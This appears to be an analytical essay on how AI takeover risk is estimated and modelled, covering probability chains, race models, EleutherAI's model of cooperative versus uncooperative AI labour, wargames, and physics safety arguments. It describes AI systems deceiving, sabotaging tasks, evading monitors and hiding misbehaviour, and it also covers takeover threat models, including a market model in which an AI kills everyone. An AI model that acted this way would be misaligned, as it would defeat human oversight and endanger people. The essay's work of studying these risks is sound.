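A chain with two links shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each link is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their mean is 25 percent, but their median and geometric mean are both 9 percent. One low probability makes the product low, and a high one can't make up for it, because no probability exceeds 100 percent. Most products are therefore low, and a few very high ones pull up the mean.

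The mean is the right figure for someone deciding how worried to be, although the essay treats 1.6 percent as the best summary of what its respondents believe. If a coin toss decides whether catastrophe is certain or impossible, the chance of catastrophe is one half, but the geometric mean of 100 percent and 0 percent is zero. Uncertainty about the links lowers the median chance of catastrophe without making anyone safer. Martin, Chrisman and Englander noticed that this effect reverses if you describe the same problem as a chain of things that must go right. Uncertainty about those links then lowers the median chance of survival, so the world appears more dangerous.

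The method comes from research on why we see no alien civilisations, where it works well. Those researchers estimate the probability that no other civilisations exist, which can be high even when the average number of civilisations is large. With AI, the quantity being averaged is already a probability of the event.

One argument for using geometric averages to combine different people's opinions is that a single very high answer can dominate an arithmetic mean. But this does not support the essay's conclusion that we probably live in a low-risk world. A respondent who answers 10 percent and one who answers 90 percent are giving different opinions about the same world, so mixing their answers at random does not produce a sample of possible worlds.

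The result also depends on whether the links vary independently. If both links in the small example depend on a single fact, such as how good AI systems are at deception, they might both be 10 percent or both be 90 percent. Their product is then 1 or 81 percent, and its mean rises from 25 to 41 percent. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* acknowledges that its method fails when answers are correlated.

The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. The self-described experts and the other respondents mostly agreed, except on whether a misbehaving AI's power would grow until it disempowered humanity. The experts gave this an average probability of 76 percent, compared with 57 percent for the whole group. Answers to that question also differed the most between respondents with low products and those with high ones, so evidence about whether people could contain such a system would narrow the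 range more than evidence about incentives, for example.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might escape. There are four of them. Science might never produce extremely powerful AI, or people might ban it. If it does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or we might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures:

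| Estimator | Scientific barrier | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The four middle columns give the chance that each escape works. The optimist's and pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine for each escape and by a factor of 6,561 for destruction. The paper mistakenly describes the larger factor as the gap between their estimates of survival, which are 99.99 and 34 percent and differ by a factor of about three.

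These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover thousands of years instead of about fifty. They also count as survival a future in which AI systems rule politically but leave people free in their private lives, even though that would be a takeover if people had not agreed to it.

The main contribution of Cappelen and colleagues is to make optimists state what they are relying on. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance that extremely powerful AI never arrives. To keep the risk of destruction below 5 percent, they still need more than a 75 percent chance that good goals or oversight will save us if it does arrive. The paper argues that each way of avoiding destruction faces its own obstacle. A ban, for instance, needs every competitor to stop, and oversight has to keep working as AI becomes more powerful. This is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses the risk without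 explaining how people would avoid it, but it doesn't establish how likely a ban, good goals, or oversight is to fail.

One escape can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is frightened enough to ban further research. Ten years later, a stronger system defeats the same technology. In this case better oversight has made a ban less likely, so an estimate that treated the two as independent would be wrong.

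### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With an even chance at each stage, his overall chance was about 2 percent. After Trump had survived four stages, the same reasoning put his chance at 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Each success was evidence that Silver had misjudged the race, and therefore that Trump would survive the next stage too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

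The multiplication is correct if the inputs are, but they are hard to estimate. For premise 5, Carlsmith has to imagine a world where companies have already deployed systems that did $1 trillion of damage, and ask what else would have to be true there. People may not adjust their views enough when they do this. They may also avoid answers close to 100 percent, in which case every added premise lowers the final estimate. Someone who answered 50 percent to every premise would get 6.25 percent from four premises and 1.6 percent from six.

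Carlsmith acknowledges both dangers and tested for them by rewriting his argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He admits that this is a weak check, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. His better reply is that a shorter argument can hide necessary steps. Someone who estimates the chance of takeover directly still has to assume something about whether AI will seek power and whether people will stop it.

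The chain also omits the other routes to takeover that Carlsmith mentions, so he accepts that his product is a lower bound on catastrophe from power-seeking AI, given his inputs. If those routes had, for example, a 3 percent chance of leading to catastrophe whenever the chain failed, the total would rise from 5.1 to about 8 percent.

Omissions have the opposite effect on the survival stories. If there were a fifth way to survive, with a 30 percent chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's figure would fall from 6.25 to about 4.4 percent. Cappelen and colleagues allow for adding such a category, though they doubt it would be enough to support the strong optimist's position. Unknown possibilities in general therefore don't favor either side, because some would lead to takeover and others would prevent it.

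### Opinions as inputs to policy

All of these inputs are opinions. Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. The survey has the same problem, and adding respondents wouldn't remove a bias that most of them share.

In *AI existential risk probabilities*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such figures, though they don't mind researchers producing them. A policymaker who restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Insurers can justify the risk they assign to a driver with records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit, though nobody has seen one end civilisation, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics.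 AI takeover has neither a record of similar events nor an established theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement.

Those judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 percent, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. The median among people with excellent forecasting records was 0.38 percent.

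A good forecasting record doesn't settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling them apart. This is a strong argument against using track records to choose between an estimate of 1 percent and one of 1 in a million. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss an estimate of 20 percent, because scoring quickly exposes forecasters who are that far wrong about ordinary events. However, skill at predicting elections might not carry over to AI.

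If the numbers are this unreliable, they also can't justify confidence that the risk is negligible. As Carlsmith observes, our actions are often bets about the future, even if nobody has made a forecast. A government that leaves AI alone is also making a bet. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restrictions need a justification and leaving people alone doesn't. That principle seems reasonable for burdensome restrictions, but less so for light precautions such as testing, which could be worthwhile across most of the range of estimates. Working out which policies are worthwhile at which level of risk requires a different kind of model.

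### How much danger to accept

Economists have built models of this kind. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. He assumes values for that risk rather than estimating it, and says they are "completely made up".

In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate g for each year that people use it, and each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. It is worth continuing as long as

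δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States v is about 6. If g is 10 percent and δ is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent, so people should never start. If δ is 1 percent, they should start, and stop when v reaches 10. (Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.)

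How soon they stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, v reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, they stop after about four and a half years, by which time they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

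A second model has a single gamble at the start, in an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. It gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the coefficient is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite riches justify only a small gamble. Longer lives justify a much bigger one, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

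Carlsmith's estimate of 7.9 percent, which assumes that powerful AI becomes possible, is above some of these limits and far below others. The comparison is rough because people might survive a takeover, whereas everyone dies in Jones's catastrophe. Two people who agree on 7.9 percent could still disagree about whether to build AI if only one expects it to cure diseases or if one cares less about risk, so someone who wants to build it may still accept Carlsmith's argument.

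The high limits depend on debatable choices. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse, and he accepts that this could lower the limits. His model also assumes that society must take the gamble now or never. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* allows society to pause to work on safety and the economy to grow without AI, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

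Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and estimates the value of making it safe. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. His main case has a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until the danger has passed, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

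This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because the case for spending something holds across a wide range of risk estimates. Halving the risk to 0.5 percent lowers the best level of spending to 8.3 percent of GDP. Solving Jones's equation for other values shows that some spending is worthwhile whenever the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.24 percent.

The conclusion is much more sensitive to how effectively spending reduces risk. Jones assumes, without data, that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable risk. If it would eliminate less than about 15 percent, the optimal spending under his equation is zero, even with a 1 percent risk of extinction. So a government that trusted Carlsmith's chain completely would still need to know whether safety research works, which none of the six premises addresses.

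## Simulations of the contest for control

Carlsmith had to judge for himself how likely power-seeking AI was to disempower humanity. A modeller can replace some of that judgement with rules for what AI systems and people do, and then work out who ends up in control. We learn less from the result when the rules already assume much of it.

### A market where one trader can kill the rest

One reply to Cowen's challenge, aimed at sceptical economists, adapts the textbook model of a market. Each consumer starts with a stock of goods, always wants more of everything, and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. In the adapted version, one consumer is a superintelligent AI that decides, before trading begins, whether to kill everyone else and take their goods.

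The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. Suppose the AI starts with 10 of the 100 units of wheat and 10 of the 100 units of steel. It can trade some steel for wheat, but the other consumers will keep something for themselves. Killing them gives the AI all 200 units.

The author assumes an AI that can kill everyone without any loss to itself and cares only about its own goods. The incentive to kill follows almost immediately from these assumptions, as the author more or less admits. But the model does separate the objection that the AI couldn't kill everyone from the objection that its developers would give it better goals.

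The result also depends on the assumption that nobody in this market produces anything. Suppose the AI could seize 180 units by killing everyone, or gain 20 units a year by trading with people who keep farming and making steel. Ten years of trade would be worth more to a patient AI than the seizure. The incentive to kill would return if the AI could run the farms and mills better without people. A useful model would therefore need to compare people's output with that of the machines that might replace them.

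### Racing developers

Race models address the earlier question of why developers would build an AI that they know might be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

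A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

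s = μ/(e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 percent. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster in other cases with μ = 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
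|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, more information does too. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The effect of information is a good example of a model producing a result that was not obviously built into its assumptions.

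Armstrong and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that the first AI will be extremely powerful and that skimping on precautions makes a disaster more likely. Nobody knows how to measure μ for a real company, so the percentages are useful for comparing races but not for forecasting the outcome of one.

Later race models differ on whether fear of a disaster could stop the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players keep racing however large the catastrophe they would share. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could instead drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

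A small example shows how race models can reach such different conclusions. Suppose a country can deploy a risky AI today, with a 20 percent chance of a disaster that causes every country a loss of D. If its rival would otherwise deploy an equally risky AI tomorrow, the country faces an expected loss of 0.2 × D whatever it does, so the size of D doesn't affect its decision and it deploys to get the advantage of going first. But if the rival would also hold back, the country can avoid the loss by waiting, and it will wait if D is large enough to outweigh that advantage. We need evidence about how governments respond to each other's restraint to know which case applies.

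### Two pools of AI labour

These race models include competition between developers, but not a contest between AI and the people trying to stop it. EleutherAI, an AI research group, models that contest in *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026). The paper divides all the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI into two pools. Cooperative work makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work makes them harder. Each kind of work tends to lead to more of the same kind. A single AI system can contribute to both pools, so one that misbehaves on 5 percent of its tasks adds 5 percent of its work to the uncooperative pool.

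Four things determine how the pools change:

- **Leakage:** people and cooperative AI accidentally produce some uncooperative AI.
- **Relative propagation:** uncooperative work may reproduce itself more or less effectively than cooperative work.
- **Detection:** people and cooperative AI build monitoring tools, but uncooperative AI develops ways to evade them, and AI systems also become harder to monitor as they grow more complex.
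- **Repair:** developers fix the problems they have found, at a limited rate.

The model measures time by the growth of automation instead of by the calendar. Its clock, σ, goes up by one each time the amount of AI labour multiplies by about 2.7. Fast and slow takeoffs therefore follow the same path at different speeds, and EleutherAI can avoid predicting how fast AI will improve, which forecasts such as the AI Futures Model are made to do.

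Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour. When people and cooperative AI have the same leakage rate, as in EleutherAI's central case, the main equations are

dq/dσ = γ × (Fᵤ/F − q)

Fᵤ = (1 − O) × [k × (1 − q + h) + r × q]

F is all new AI labour, and Fᵤ is the uncooperative part of it. In the first equation, the uncooperative share of all AI labour moves towards the uncooperative share of new AI labour at a speed γ, which depends on how quickly new AI systems replace old ones. In the second equation, k is the leakage rate, h is the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, r is relative propagation, and O is the fraction of uncooperative work intercepted by repairs.

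The starting values come from published tests. OpenAI's monitors found deception rates between 1.6 and 4.8 percent, depending on the model. Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2 to 3 percent of simulated coding and research tasks, though in far fewer when the scenarios were more natural. EleutherAI takes 2.5 percent as the observed rate and assumes that monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour, so the true share starts at 5 percent. It sets leakage at 6.2 percent, which keeps the share roughly steady under today's conditions, and sets r at 1, so neither pool reproduces better than the other.

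### Why the share rises to 25 percent

With these values, the uncooperative share rises from 5 percent and eventually settles at about 25 percent. Solving the equations at a few points shows why:

| Situation | New labour from leakage | New labour from uncooperative AI reproducing itself | Fraction intercepted | Uncooperative share of new labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with q at 5% | 6.1% | 0.8% | 28% | 5.1% |
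| Negligible human labour, q at 5% | 5.9% | 5.0% | 26% | 8.2% |
| Negligible human labour, q at 10% | 5.6% | 10.0% | 24% | 12.1% |
| Negligible human labour, q at 25% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 19% | 25.0% |

(The last three rows assume that monitoring and evasion have had time to adjust to the current share.)

At the start, people contribute five times as much to AI development as AI does. The 5 percent of AI labour that is uncooperative is therefore less than 1 percent of the whole workforce and has little influence on the next generation. As AI takes over the work, the same 5 percent has about six times as much influence. As the uncooperative share grows, it also weakens monitoring, so repairs intercept a smaller fraction. The share stops rising when it is the same in new labour as in existing labour.

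EleutherAI treats any share above 10 percent as high-risk, but calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. The central path crosses it when AI is doing about ten times as much work as people, which happens after about 28 months if automation doubles every five months. Nothing special happens when AI labour first equals human labour, and people don't hand over control at any single moment.

### What would change the result

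The outcome is sensitive to several of the inputs. In each row below, everything else keeps its central value:

| Change | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| Leakage is half as high | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces 30 percent less effectively than cooperative work | About 10% |
| Monitoring is three times as effective | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known problems six times as fast | About 10% |
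| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces 4 percent more effectively than cooperative work | Nearly 100% |

Faster repairs have limited value because developers can fix only the problems they have found. Even extremely fast repairs would leave the share at about 8 percent. Changes to today's human workforce, such as making people better at monitoring, do not affect the long-run share, because human labour becomes a negligible part of the total.

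The last row of the table is the biggest problem for forecasting, because a difference of 4 percent in relative propagation separates a share of 25 percent from almost complete takeover, and nobody has measured relative propagation. EleutherAI sets it to 1, mainly because it has no strong reason to favour either pool. It also argues that cooperative AI could copy any good strategy for reproduction that uncooperative AI found. That may be true of strategies such as sharing useful code, but cooperative AI might refuse to copy one that relies on deception.

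To allow for this uncertainty, EleutherAI ran the model many times with seven parameters drawn at random. In 35 percent of these runs, the share stayed below 10 percent in the long term. This figure depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so we should not treat it as the chance that people will stay in control. Relative propagation, for instance, was drawn from a range of 0.85 to 1.35. Seventy percent of that range favours uncooperative AI, and all of it is above 0.7, the value that would bring the central path down to the danger line.

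In further runs, leakage and propagation fluctuated over time as AI systems found new ways to spread their traits and people blocked them. The proportion of safe runs fell from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on how large and how extreme the fluctuations were. A temporary advantage adds little safety when it favors cooperative AI, but it can lead to a permanent loss of control when it favors uncooperative AI.

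The model's clock also assumes that repairs speed up along with everything else. The speed of takeoff makes no difference only if this is true. EleutherAI estimates from Anthropic's reports that known kinds of misbehaviour have been halving about every four months, and converts this into a repair rate of 1.27 by assuming that automation doubles every five months. If automation doubled every three months and repairs kept their current pace, the repair rate would fall to about 0.76, which is low enough for uncooperative AI to take over if the other values are unchanged. A fast takeoff could therefore be much more dangerous than a slow one if repairs depend on people holding meetings and approving changes.

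### What the model leaves out

EleutherAI acknowledges that the model could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The model treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, although most of it does not, as a crude allowance for AI systems that may later become better at passing on their traits. If they don't, the model greatly overstates the danger. It could also understate the danger, because it holds leakage constant, and leakage might rise if more ambitious AI systems meet more conflicts between their tasks and their safety rules.

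Repairs in the model never affect cooperative work by mistake, so it can't estimate the full downside of stricter oversight. People in the model keep devoting the same proportion of effort to safety even as they watch misbehaviour rise. Uncooperative AI hides and reproduces but never attacks the cooperative pool, and the cooperative pool never runs out of capacity to correct it. For these reasons, EleutherAI trusts the model only while the cooperative pool is much larger than the uncooperative one.

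The model therefore covers the approach to a loss of control better than the loss itself. A share of 25 percent also doesn't mean that a takeover is a quarter complete, because the pool could consist of many AI systems that cheat on different tasks for different reasons, and the equations don't give them a common goal. To cover Carlsmith's fifth premise, the model would also have to represent how such systems disempower humanity.

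EleutherAI also tried to reproduce *AI 2027*, and gave the AI that turns against its company a leakage rate of 90 percent. Monitoring and repair would then both need to be 30 times as effective to hold the uncooperative share at just over 10 percent. In the scenario's safer ending, the company slows progress roughly tenfold and, by EleutherAI's estimate, puts about ten times as much into safety. If returns to safety spending follow a square root, these steps multiply safety work by 10 × √10, or about 32, relative to progress in AI. The match with the required factor of 30 is suggestive but weak, because the scenario never gives a leakage rate, and assuming 80 or 99 percent would have made the required factor very different.

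### Testing the model

Unlike most takeover models, this one makes several predictions that can be checked before a takeover. One is that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI system, because monitoring tools improve while the system stays the same. Anthropic has repeatedly scored older models with newer versions of Petri, an automated auditing toolkit, and published the results in its model cards, the reports that accompany new models. EleutherAI compared these cards and found that a given model's score for misaligned behaviour tended to rise.

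This supports the model only slightly. Anyone who thinks auditing tools are improving would expect the same result, even if they think uncooperative AI will never spread. From one card to the next, Anthropic also changed the AI models that judge the results. Judges that are stricter or raise more false alarms could increase the scores without finding any new misbehaviour.

It would be more informative to test whether the scores eventually stop rising. The model implies that they should, as long as auditors use tasks typical of the old system's work. Suppose auditors found misbehaviour in 2 percent of a system's tasks when it was new, and the figure later levelled off at 4 percent. If the new audits were reliable, the original ones must have caught about half of the misbehaviour. Repeating this for several generations of systems would show whether monitoring is keeping up. These tests would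 require developers to preserve old models, auditing tools and records of how they used the models.

The model also implies that observed misbehaviour will start to rise faster as AI takes over more of its own development, unless people do more to stop it. That prediction is riskier, since misbehaviour could easily stay flat or keep falling. Evidence that AI systems were passing misbehaviour on to other systems would also strengthen the case, because this causes the rise in the model.

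Sudden failures should be easier to notice than gradual ones. If the uncooperative share of AI jumped from 5 to 50 percent while monitors caught only a tenth of it, observed misbehaviour would still rise from 0.5 to 5 percent. Uncooperative AI needs time to develop better ways of hiding, so people could see the change for a while.

### Safe paths and their unsafe twins

Observed misbehaviour gives some warning even when the change is gradual. On the central path, it rises from 2.5 to about 8 percent while the true share rises from 5 to 25 percent. In the random runs, EleutherAI checked whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level at two later points:

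| When people check | Proportion that end safely if misbehaviour is at or below today's level | Proportion that end safely if it is above today's level |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

Since 35 percent of all runs end safely, a good result favours a safe outcome by about 2.8 to 1 at the first check and about 7 to 1 at the second. That is useful evidence, but by the second check AI is already doing five sixths of the work.

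However, no record of observed misbehaviour can show that a path is safe. For every safe path in the sample, there was an unsafe one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe path's forever. Two points is a wide margin when the starting level is only 2.5 percent, since paths at 2 and 4 percent would count as a match. A more precise measurement might separate some of these pairs, but a low observed rate could still mean either that AI systems rarely misbehave or that they hide their misbehaviour.

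EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter explanation of the model, answers that deceptive AI would find it much harder to change the rates of leakage and propagation than to hide its misbehaviour. This is probably true, but researchers have to estimate those rates from the misbehaviour they can see. If an AI system hides enough of its misbehaviour, the estimates will be wrong even if the rates stay the same.

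Some parameters are much easier to measure than others. Developers can already track how fast known problems decline, and repeated audits could reveal the true rate of misbehaviour in older systems. Researchers could then use that rate to estimate leakage. These measurements would all arrive late, which matters if conditions change quickly. EleutherAI suggests that developers could allow for the delay by building new AI with the help of older systems whose behaviour they understand better.

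Relative propagation is the hardest to measure. It depends on the best strategy that uncooperative AI can find in the real world, which a laboratory can't fully imitate. Tests of whether an AI system can copy itself without help cover only one route to propagation. A system might also influence its successors through the training data it produces, for example.

The central case assumes that monitoring will keep catching 50 percent of all misbehaviour as long as most AI labour is cooperative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from tests at the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. If monitoring caught only 30 percent of misbehaviour in the long run and the other central values stayed the same, the model would produce a nearly complete takeover.

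EleutherAI concludes that developers should roughly triple their investment in safety. That figure comes from the central path, so it is only as reliable as the assumptions about leakage and propagation. EleutherAI's advice to prepare to change course quickly has better support, because observed misbehaviour rises before control is lost in most of the dangerous runs.

### Putting people in the simulation

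Researchers often use games with human players to study how people might respond to such a warning. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025, with 50 players in total. Policy analysts and current and former officials played the senior members of the US National Security Council (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players must advise the president without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

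The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down computer networks before it spread further. They thought doing both would be very difficult. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems, or even knew which ones were most at risk.

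Smith and colleagues wrote the loss of control into the scenario, so the exercise provides no evidence about how likely it is. It produced a list of obstacles to a response, and of tools and plans that might help. The list is relevant to Carlsmith's fifth premise, since people are less likely to contain a rogue AI if they spend the first week preparing to fight China. But we can't infer from four games with different players, some of them junior analysts, how long a real government would take to respond.

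Other games leave more of the outcome open by having someone play the AI. Steven Adler, in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, describes taking that role in an exercise based on *AI 2027*. He points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's. A human victory in such a game might therefore mean only that the person playing the AI missed a winning strategy.

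Researchers can also use language models as the players, which makes it practical to run a game thousands of times. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts leading models in charge of rival powers in simulated nuclear crises. It cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Running the same scenario thousands of times would give a precise estimate of how often those models escalate, but rewording the scenario might change that estimate.

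## Calculations and proofs that could rule the risk out

Simulations can show people keeping control of AI under some assumptions, but not under all possible ones. Physicists have at least twice made a stronger case against a feared global catastrophe, and their methods suggest what it would take to do the same for AI takeover.

### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy from fusion would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Robert Oppenheimer took a train from California to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a leading expert on how very hot gases cool.

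Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the answer in a secret report in 1946. The reaction can spread only if hot air produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

Nuclei release energy when they fuse and pass some of it to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. The X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

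Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch, that each reaction releases the largest plausible amount of energy, and that this energy stays where it is produced. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank to a factor of less than 3 at around 100 billion degrees, but heating enough air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel, compared with about one kilogram in the first atomic bomb.

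They still wanted more research, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion and found that it happens less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that the oceans could ignite only if seawater had about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it does and the bomb were about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

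Bethe (1946), who had led the theory division at Los Alamos, added evidence from the stars. A bomb of that time heated the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Stars contain all the common elements of air and water, yet their main reactions are extremely slow. The Sun would take several million years to use up its carbon if the reactions did not replace it. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' estimates of the temperatures inside stars also depended on theory.

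### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders later caused similar fears. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN smashes protons together at very high energy. Some people worried that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also worried about "strangelets", a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

Cosmic rays already cause such collisions naturally. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that the LHC will produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed, about a hundred thousand times the LHC's expected total. The Sun has a larger surface and has received about a billion times that total.

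This comparison is incomplete because anything a cosmic ray creates moves fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas something created in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answer this objection in stages. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost immediately. If they did not, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays, and both have survived. If the black holes were stable and neutral, very dense stars would still have stopped them. In that case, either the black holes grow too slowly to threaten the Earth for billions of years, or they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

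The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. By then an earlier American collider had been running for five years, and the safety report used to justify it had overlooked the problem. They repaired the argument by considering when planets form. If planet-destroying disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. They put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

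Both arguments used laws that physicists had tested in other settings. The scientists could also assume the worst possible value for an unknown quantity and still find a wide margin of safety, because a nitrogen nucleus has a definite size and a collision has a definite energy. More extreme events than the planned experiment had also already occurred in nature.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

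An argument that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely can itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only the first factor, the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Suppose it gives one in a billion, and we think there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed. The answer then depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe would be if the reasoning were flawed:

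| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues use the middle row as their example, where the risk is a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering that figure further would barely change the risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

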